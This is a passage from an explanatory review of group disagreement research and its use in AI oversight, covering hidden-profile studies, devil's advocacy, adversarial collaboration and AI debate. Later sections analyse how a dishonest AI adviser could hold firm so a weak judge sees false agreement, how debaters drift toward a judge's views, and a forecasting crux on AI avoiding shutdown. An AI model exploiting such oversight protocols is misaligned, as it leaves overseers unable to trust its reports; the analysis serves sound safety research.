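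Mathematics also made it easier to set the rules. Without an answer key, a developer could see that the critic was winning almost every debate, but couldn't easily tell whether the solutions were bad or the critic was bluffing. For tasks such as assessing a research plan, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful AI judge, excluded from the training, in place of an answer key. Developers could then compare word limits and other rules, but they would miss any mistake that both judges made.

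## Whether dissent must be sincere to help

In most debates between AI systems, the experimenter or the reward determines which side a debater argues for, much as a committee assigns a position to a devil's advocate. If opposition helps by bringing out facts and errors, an appointed opponent should be as useful as a sincere one. But if it helps through the way people react to one another, a sincere objection should do more than the same words from someone playing a part. Psychologists have tested this mainly with small groups choosing between several options.

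### When every member prefers the wrong option

Much of the evidence comes from *hidden-profile* tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the group has enough information to identify the best option, but no member has enough alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives a simple version with two job candidates and three judges. All the judges know candidate A's weaknesses and candidate B's strengths. The other facts are divided among the judges.

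| | A's strengths | A's weaknesses | B's strengths | B's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to all three judges | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Known only to judge 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to judge 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to judge 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| What each judge knows | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each judge sees more weaknesses than strengths in A and more strengths than weaknesses in B, so they vote unanimously for B, the worse candidate. Adding judges with the same kind of information wouldn't change the result. Pooling their votes doesn't help, because votes leave out the facts that the right answer depends on. If the judges listed everything they knew, A would win easily.

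Groups often fail to pool what their members know. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did when some facts were known only to some members, an arrangement called a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information, and they talked far more about facts everyone already knew than about facts only some members knew.

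Part of the reason is that a fact known to more people is more likely to come up. If each of three people has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 87.5 per cent of the time and a fact known to only one comes up half the time. People also tend to mention facts that favour their own choice, and some groups stop after comparing preferences.

Repetition further distorts judgment. Fiedler and his co-authors played people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good qualities and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Listeners who heard every fact once rated them about 60 and 46 out of 100, respectively. When the speakers repeated the weaker applicant's good qualities and the stronger one's bad ones, the ratings were 55 for the stronger applicant and 56 for the weaker. Listeners who were told to ignore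 repetitions still gave 55 and 60. The experiment involved no discussion and nobody had a position to defend, so a group that keeps returning to its shared facts could mislead itself even after someone has mentioned the unshared ones.

### How two wrong opinions can lead to a right one

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but it didn't. Groups that were supposed to disagree chose the best option 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups that were supposed to agree. The experiment may not have been a fair test, because Stasser and Titus gave members different facts in the hope that they would form different preferences, and this produced the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups.

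*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) avoided the problem by asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups. Students in Munich acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, C, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Before the discussion, each student knew only three of C's strengths but all three weaknesses, and all four strengths of each other candidate but only two of the six weaknesses. The groups of three knew that one candidate was clearly the best, and had to reach a unanimous decision from memory.

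| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Full information, no hidden profile | 100% |
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two against one, all wrong | 28% |
| Three different candidates, all wrong | 25% |
| Two against one, and the one prefers C | 65% |
| Three different candidates, one of them C | 59% |

Groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong found the right answer in 12 of 46 cases, compared with 2 of 28 for groups that agreed. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), so its size is uncertain. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed.

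Adding a second opinion helps even if it is also wrong, because people who disagree have a reason to point out the weaknesses of each other's choices. Suppose one member wants A and another wants B. A's supporter has a reason to mention the two weaknesses of B that nobody else knows about, and B's supporter has a reason to do the same for A. Once the group knows all their weaknesses, A and B each have four strengths and six weaknesses. C has three known strengths and three known weaknesses, so it looks better than either, even if nobody has mentioned its hidden strengths. If all three members want A, none of them has a reason to bring up A's weaknesses.

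The recordings of the discussions broadly fit this explanation. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed mentioned 54 per cent and talked for 15. One group in agreement exchanged no facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also found that the all-wrong groups who disagreed talked more about C, and that this statistically accounted for their advantage. This correlation doesn't prove that talking about C caused the better decisions. Longer discussion is probably not enough. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) used a similar task about hiring a university teacher, and found no clear difference in length between the discussions of the 23 groups that chose correctly and the 21 that didn't.

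When one member preferred C from the start, 26 of 42 groups chose C. A majority vote would never have chosen it, and letting a random member decide would have chosen it a third of the time. The member who preferred C had no more facts than the others and couldn't have proved the case alone. C, the right answer, therefore had more influence than its share of supporters, which Hu and colleagues' theorem about multi-agent debate assumes and the urn model leaves out. But the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would prefer C. Students who saw merit in C from incomplete information may have been better at weighing evidence, which could explain some of the effect.

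### Objections on assignment

These results fit the general account, because opposed preferences made people reveal facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The explanation doesn't seem to require sincerity, since a student told to argue for B would have had just as good a reason to mention A's weaknesses.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to work on a business problem. With devil's advocacy, some members criticised a plan the others had made. With *dialectical inquiry*, they also proposed a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the problem until they reached a consensus. Both techniques led to better recommendations than consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg later found, in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989), that groups using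 either technique made better recommendations than their average member did, while consensus groups did not.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on these techniques found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. Much of this research measures the quality of a strategy, which someone has to assess because there is no known correct answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise a different concern, that the techniques also structure the discussion. A group told to spend twenty minutes on criticism might benefit from the time spent rather than from the opposition.

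*Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of assigned advocacy in teams, used a task with a right answer. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, though according to the study, the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong option.

An assigned objection therefore seems better than none. To test whether a sincere one is better still, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only what people believed about the speaker. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written in advance by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low.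 In some conditions, a third argued for a high award and was presented either as sincere or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the devil's advocate appeared to have made them think mainly of further support for what they already believed.

The next experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, rather than their thoughts. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew held the assigned view, one who they knew held the opposite view, and one whose view they didn't know. Sincere dissent outperformed all three.

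Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how groups search for information. Groups tend to ask for more material that supports the option they already favour than material that opposes it. In this experiment, real differences of opinion did more to prevent that bias than devil's advocacy. The members' confidence helped to explain the result, presumably because a group that is less sure has more reason to read the case against its plan.

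None of these three comparisons between real and assigned dissent measured whether people reached the right answer. A hiring committee could think of more options and read more balanced evidence and still choose the wrong pilot. The studies that measured correct decisions compared either real or assigned dissent with no dissent, so they can't show how many fewer correct decisions a group would make if it assigned someone to disagree instead of including a real dissenter.

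### What a sincere objection tells the listener

Even a perfectly rational listener would treat sincere and assigned dissent differently, so the advantage of sincerity is not only a matter of human psychology. Suppose the footbridge calculation is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each engineer who reads it independently is right 70 per cent of the time. If two engineers say it is sound, the probability that it is sound rises to about 84 per cent. If a third sincerely says it is faulty, the probability falls to 70 per cent, even before that engineer gives any reasons. If someone told the third engineer to object, the objection alone is no evidence, and the probability stays at about 84 per cent unless the reasons are good.

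Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates both offer arguments, but only sincere dissenters add an independent answer. A listener who puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent has more reason to keep looking than one who puts it at 16 per cent. On this reading, the experiments support the independent-answers view as much as the human-specific account, and an AI system should also respond to sincerity.

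One of Nemeth and colleagues' conditions is hard to explain this way. When participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view, they had the same evidence of a second opinion as they did from an ordinary dissenter, yet sincere dissent still worked better. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That would be a human reaction, and a machine need not share it. A rational listener might still discount the role-player a little, because someone assigned a role will argue for it whether or not they find the argument convincing.

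### The price of disagreement

Opposition can make a group less pleasant. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's experiment, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together, although their recommendations were worse. *Uncovering hidden profiles* also reports more personal friction in teams with a devil's advocate, and warns that this could make the decision harder to carry out. These results count against the preference version of the human-specific account, at least for people who have to take part in the argument, because they did better with a procedure they liked less.

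Structured dissent doesn't always leave participants less satisfied. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with either consensus or devil's advocacy.

Whether a group benefits from dissent may depend on how it treats its dissenters. In *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017) studied 92 student groups that had worked together for a semester. Each group drew a map of how twenty ideas from the course were related. The researchers scored each map's complexity by multiplying the number of links by the number of kinds of link, then dividing by the number of ideas used. Groups with more dissent drew more complex maps, but only if their members' sense of acceptance was average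 or higher. Groups with more dissent also tended to report less acceptance.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A complicated map can be wrong, and the researchers didn't assign groups to have more or less dissent. The simple correlation between dissent and complexity was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. At average levels of acceptance, the effect was significant only when the analysis adjusted for the share of women in each group. Without that adjustment, it was significant only in groups with high acceptance.

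Studies of working teams are less encouraging than laboratory experiments. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their task tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. A larger meta-analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues in 2012 didn't find this strong negative relation with performance, and its results varied with the kind of team. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) combined 78 articles on disagreement about strategy, which mostly involves a firm's top managers, and concluded that firms have not yet gained value from those managers' differing views.

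Teams may argue because they are failing, so these correlations can't show that disagreement does harm. But they are a reason not to expect much from dissent alone. In the pilot experiment, the members had no careers at stake, knew that a best answer existed, and held separate facts that would reveal it. Managers arguing about strategy may have none of these advantages.

### AI debaters with opinions of their own

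A language model may give the same answer every time it is asked a question, whether or not it has convictions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) treated this consistency as a prior belief. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, five times each, and then reworded them. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each argued both sides.

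All four were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held, including in consultancies, where nobody opposed them. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions could also explain much of the result. In debates where both models spoke at once, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same side in 84.5 per cent of them on average, even though the debaters changed. Language models learn from similar text, so the judge may well have shared the debaters' beliefs. A debater would then do better with its own position because the judge already agreed with it, not because it argued better. This is more plausible given another test, in which GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own belief and rated those against as clearer, more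 relevant and better supported by evidence.

If debaters are more likely to win when they argue for what they believe, this matters for any protocol that assigns sides. Suppose two copies of a model debate, and the side they both believe wins 60 per cent of the time. The judge is then right 60 per cent of the time when their belief is true, but only 40 per cent of the time when it is false, which is worse than chance. Swapping the copies' roles can't correct this, because when the belief is false, whichever copy defends the truth is arguing against what it believes. Assigned debate would therefore work worst on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which are the ones where a developer most needs help.

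Two models that disagree could each argue for what they believe, as in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' mixed groups, but this is possible only on questions where the available models differ. Debaters could instead choose their own sides, but they may choose the side the judge favors. When Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose views conflicted with theirs and asked which position they would rather defend, the models often switched to the judge's side. Without the description, they rarely abandoned their own. A developer could keep the judge's views from the debaters, but debaters trained on a judge's verdicts would have many chances to learn those views.

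The questions in this study had no agreed answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't measure whether assigning sides made the judge less accurate. The debaters also had no training in debate. Training made Kenton and colleagues' critics equally adversarial whatever their instructions, and enough of it might teach a debater to argue equally well for either side. The debater's beliefs would then no longer put the truth at a disadvantage when they are false, or give it an advantage when they are correct.

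## Whether opponents do better by competing or by cooperating

A debater who must defend an assigned side can't admit that the other side is right, and a debater who wants to win has little reason to. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture about his own scientific disputes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained that critics usually caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature, and declare the position destroyed. Opponents who want to settle the matter can concede points and share evidence that hurts their case. But they have less reason to look for each other's mistakes, and they have to trust each other.

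### Agreeing on the test first

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called adversarial collaboration a new method, though an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had earlier worked in much the same way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. They recommend eight steps:

1. A researcher who wants to attack someone's paper proposes joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
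2. They design a first study together. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study repeats the experiment that produced them.
4. They accept in advance that the first study won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more.
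5. They agree to publish together. If they still disagree at the end, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other pulls out.
7. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that major revisions may be impossible.

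These rules came out of a dispute about a fictional woman, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 such women fitted a description, and the estimates were higher for "bank tellers and feminists" than for "bank tellers". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "and" as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which includes friends who aren't colleagues. If Hertwig was right, the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" should remove the mistake.

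| Experiment | Other categories each person judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | 1 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | 0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | 5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected the result to depend on whether people also judged an unrelated category. They still disagreed about the cause, but each conceded that his own explanation was incomplete.

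### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers tried to work out how both findings could be right. Mellers acted as facilitator, and Deaton didn't take part.

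Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Killingsworth had asked 33,391 employed Americans, at random moments on their phones, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale. The opponents agreed that Killingsworth's measure was better, but also that the levelling-off was real and so should appear somewhere in his data. They guessed that it was confined to an unhappy minority. Adjusted for inflation, the earlier threshold was at most $97,000, so they looked for the change by comparing incomes below and above $100,000.

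They looked separately at people who were unhappy, average or happy for their income. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile, the slope changed only from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000, which nobody had predicted. These bends roughly cancel out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had found a straight line.

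Most people got the highest possible happiness score on the yes-or-no questions, so the questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't rank the rest. Killingsworth had the data to find the levelling-off but missed it because he looked only at averages. All these differences are small. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers declared their conflict resolved in the subtitle of their joint paper, but Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, objected that the analysis doesn't show whether money relieves anyone's unhappiness. Richer and poorer people differ in many other ways, and the analysis adjusted for none of them. The unhappiest 15 per cent of people earning $50,000 are also different people from the unhappiest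 15 per cent of those earning $150,000, so the curve doesn't follow one unhappy group as it gets richer. Killingsworth and colleagues had said they were only describing associations, but they also wrote that the unhappy group's suffering diminishes as income rises. Both sides accepted this wording, so neither had a reason to challenge it. Outsiders raised the problem in a critical letter, the kind of exchange that adversarial collaboration is meant to replace.

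### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium took on a harder dispute, between two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how far a network can influence itself, and they place it mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is essential to this. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance which results would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without them.

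Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Electrodes inside the skull recorded brain activity in 34 patients, and scanners recorded it in the other participants.

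| What the test examined | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The back of the cortex. Confirmed. | The front as well. Confirmed for the kind of picture, but not for which way a face was turned. |
| Activity while the picture stays in view | Steady activity at the back. Found, but at few electrodes. | Bursts at the front when the picture appears and when it disappears. Only the first burst occurred. |
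| Connections between regions | Sustained synchrony within the back. Not found. | Brief synchrony between the front and specialised areas. Absent on the planned measure, present on a second one. |

Each theory therefore failed a test that its own supporters had accepted as important. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts in the planned analysis. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on what such measurements can establish, argues that insensitive equipment can't explain this result, because the same sites responded strongly when a picture appeared, and other regions responded when it disappeared.

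The two sides had agreed on the rules but still disagreed about the result. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised that two of their three predictions had held. Workspace theorists published their own interpretation, and the consortium declined to name a winner. Ferrante and colleagues had also acknowledged that, because the experiment tested claims about brain regions, theorists on either side could give up those claims and keep the mathematical core of their theory.

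The wider field didn't become more civil either. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a "particularly low point" that year.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in 2026, continues this work by setting out similar tests in monkeys and mice. For some tests, the researchers will keep collecting data until the results are at least ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival, which should leave fewer ambiguous failures to dispute.

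### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

No experiment can yet show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about such risks. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, which here meant questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, summarises what happened. These are the median forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning roughly human extinction or a collapse almost as complete:

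| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points and the sceptics by 0.02. One leading crux, meaning a question whose answer could narrow the disagreement, was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected even one of their best cruxes to close only about one point of the remaining twenty-point gap.

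Such questions help only if both sides agree on what would count as an answer. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant that surviving copies could start new ones, or that the system could break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to opposing views would then have changed people's minds more. The project did clarify where the two groups differ. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Much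 of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing. The subtitle of the researchers' journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), describes the work as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### Changing minds and producing evidence

Kahneman wouldn't have been surprised that so few people changed their minds. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once ran a series of experiments to decide which of them was right about attention. Each time, the loser had agreed beforehand that the result would count against their theory, but explained it away within minutes. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, it is hard to see how a theory could produce the result a rival predicts, but afterwards it is much easier to find a small change to the theory that would allow it.

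He still thought the method worthwhile because it produces better evidence. Researchers tend to choose experiments that their own theory will pass, without noticing that they do so, whereas an opponent pushes for ones it might fail. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that turned out wrong. This disappointed him at first, but he later thought it desirable. By that standard the consciousness study succeeded, since supporters of two theories that had each gathered support separately now have specific failures to explain.

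It is harder to say how much of this depended on cooperation, because none of these three projects had a control group. Nobody gave the same dispute to researchers who exchanged critiques in the usual way, or to a neutral team with the same data and budget. The income study reanalysed data that Killingsworth already had, and a careful statistician could have found the pattern alone. The concerned forecasters might have lowered their estimates after thinking about the subject by themselves for two months. People who agree to work with an opponent may also be unusually fair-minded. The cases show that cooperation can produce useful results, but not that it produces more of them than competition would.

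### AI advisers who may concede

Direct comparison is easier with AI systems because researchers can test both procedures on the same question. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using pairs of AI advisers and a weaker AI judge. In *disagreement resolution*, the two advisers first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and says who has the better argument on each. It can keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The aim is to isolate the crux, meaning the premise or step that causes the disagreement. The exchange ends when the advisers agree, or after five turns, and the judge then decides. In the comparison debates, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

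The questions were 620 expert-level multiple-choice problems on which the advisers had disagreed and exactly one of them was right.

| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's first answer, no judge | 64.6% |

Choosing at random between the advisers' two answers would have been right half the time, so the debates helped these judges only by narrowing the options to two. Disagreement resolution did much better, though always trusting the better adviser would have done better still. Because a developer may not know which adviser is better, Jiang and colleagues also chose a set of questions on which each adviser started out right about half the time. On these questions, disagreement resolution did more than follow the stronger model. It beat debate in eleven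 of twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set, with an average of about 59 per cent against 42.

Whether disagreement resolution beat debate depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from a debate. The judge also has little to contribute once the advisers agree. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the advisers' answer on 605 of the 607 questions on which they reached agreement.

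The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the advisers give way when they are wrong and hold firm when they are right. Jiang and colleagues counted each kind of move, and from their figures one can work out how often an adviser switched on any given turn:

| Adviser | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
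| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones. On the hardest set of questions, Claude's first answer was right 63.6 per cent of the time, but after it discussed the questions with GPT-4o, the judges were right less than 40 per cent of the time. Across all three sets, Claude and GPT-4o did slightly worse with disagreement resolution (56.5 per cent) than when they argued separately (59.3 per cent). GLM and Kimi did much better with disagreement resolution (67.6 per cent) than when they argued separately (54.6 per cent). Kimi seems to have been the only one of the four models that reliably kept right answers and gave up wrong ones.

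Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated. They measure calibration by the squared gap between an adviser's stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proof guarantees a result better than a coin toss only if the average squared gap is below 0.0625. The four advisers' averages over all their moves were between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as if they had always stated 50 per cent confidence. So the theorem can't explain why disagreement resolution worked in this experiment.

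### When honesty is in doubt

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason honestly. They say debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. But debate seems less vulnerable, because an honest adviser never has to concede and gains by exposing a lie. In disagreement resolution, an honest adviser is supposed to be open to persuasion, and a dishonest one can refuse to change its position.

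Suppose Kimi has the right answer and its partner always argues for a wrong one. If Kimi switches to its partner's answer at the rate in the table, 27 per cent on each turn, it will have abandoned the right answer by the fifth turn in about 79 per cent of cases. This estimate is rough, because the rate comes from exchanges with partners that were trying to be right. Once Kimi had switched, the judge would see two advisers in agreement, which the judge in this experiment almost never questioned. A person supervising a more capable system would likewise have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

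Training could make this worse. Jiang and colleagues did not train their models on the judge's verdicts. If models were rewarded for the judge's approval, two advisers could earn it by quickly agreeing on something plausible, and neither would gain by exposing the other. Telling them to seek the truth might not help much, since rewards influenced Kenton and colleagues' critics more than instructions did.

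Competition also has drawbacks. The same critics learned to make false accusations, and in Jiang and colleagues' debates the weak judges did no better than chance. These are serious drawbacks if the advisers are honest and merely disagree. Competition is easier to justify when nobody can tell whether they are honest, because an opponent may then be the only party both able and motivated to reveal a lie. The judge must still be able to recognise the lie once someone points it out.

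The scientists' procedure relies less on trust than its name suggests. Kahneman admitted that he and Hertwig both badly wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. But an arbiter held the data, their predictions were in writing, and neither could control how the experiments came out. Disagreement resolution also leaves people free to concede, but it has none of these protections. A closer copy would have the advisers name a calculation or measurement that would settle the crux, and somebody else would carry it out. The two engineers who disagree about the footbridge could do this by agreeing to check the unit in line 23 against the supplier's data sheet. As long as neither had written the data sheet, their honesty would matter little to the result.

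## Whether one reasoner gains by arguing with itself

A reasoner that argues with itself has no partner to deceive, persuade or respect. If disagreement is part of sound reasoning as such, arguing with oneself should still help. The cognitive version of the human-specific account predicts that people will gain little from it because they judge their own arguments leniently. On the independent-answers view, a second answer from the same mind helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first answer's.

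### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested a remedy on 150 people in two experiments. One returned to the death penalty, where Lord's 1979 experiment had found that supporters and opponents each judged the study they disagreed with more harshly. Some participants had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The other experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

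The participants' bias apparently came more from lacking a procedure than from lacking goodwill. But reducing bias doesn't always make answers more accurate, and the death penalty experiment couldn't test whether it did because there was no correct answer to score against.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, studied estimates of historical dates, which have correct answers. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 events and then, without warning, to date them again. Half just made a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and then give a new one. Herzog and Hertwig averaged each person's two estimates.

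A second estimate can be less accurate than the first and still improve the average of the two, because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If an event happened in 1800 and someone first says 1850, any second estimate between 1650 and 1850 makes the average more accurate than the first estimate alone.

| First estimate averaged with | Typical reduction in error | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth |
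|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person's opposed estimate | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Arguing with oneself seemed to bring a little over half the benefit of asking somebody else. Of the 50 people who did it, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

### Whether the opposition mattered

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage in telling students to oppose their first answer. Averaging a student's two estimates cut the typical error by 5.1 years in both groups. Their result differs from the original one because students who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20 per cent of the time, while those told to oppose it almost never did.

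Suppose someone's errors on five questions are 50, 60, 100, 120 and 130 years. On a second try they repeat three answers, and averaging their first and second answers reduces the errors of 100 and 130 by 20 years each. Herzog and Hertwig took the median of the five improvements, which is zero in this example. White and Antonakis compared the median error before and after averaging, which falls from 100 to 80 years.

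Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended theirs by arguing that people's reluctance to change an answer is psychologically real and that the technique is meant to overcome it. That is a fair reason to count repeated answers. But the benefit doesn't appear on both measures, as it should if opposition gave people a better view of the question.

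A far larger study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), used about 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many small objects a container held. The closest guess won €100,000, and many people guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging even ten of them was less accurate than averaging two guesses from different people.

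To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into three parts: one that everyone shares, one habitual to the person, and one due to chance. Let the shared error be $\mu$, the variance of the habitual errors $\tau^2$ and the variance of the chance errors $\sigma^2$. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the chance errors, which leaves an expected squared error of $\mu^2 + \tau^2$. Averaging one guess from each of $T$ people leaves $\mu^2 + (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/T$. The two are equal when

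$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Habitual errors varied about twice as much as chance errors, so $T$ is about 1.5. This means that the average of one person's guesses, however many they make, is at most about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.5 people. Voting among copies of a language model is limited in the same way.

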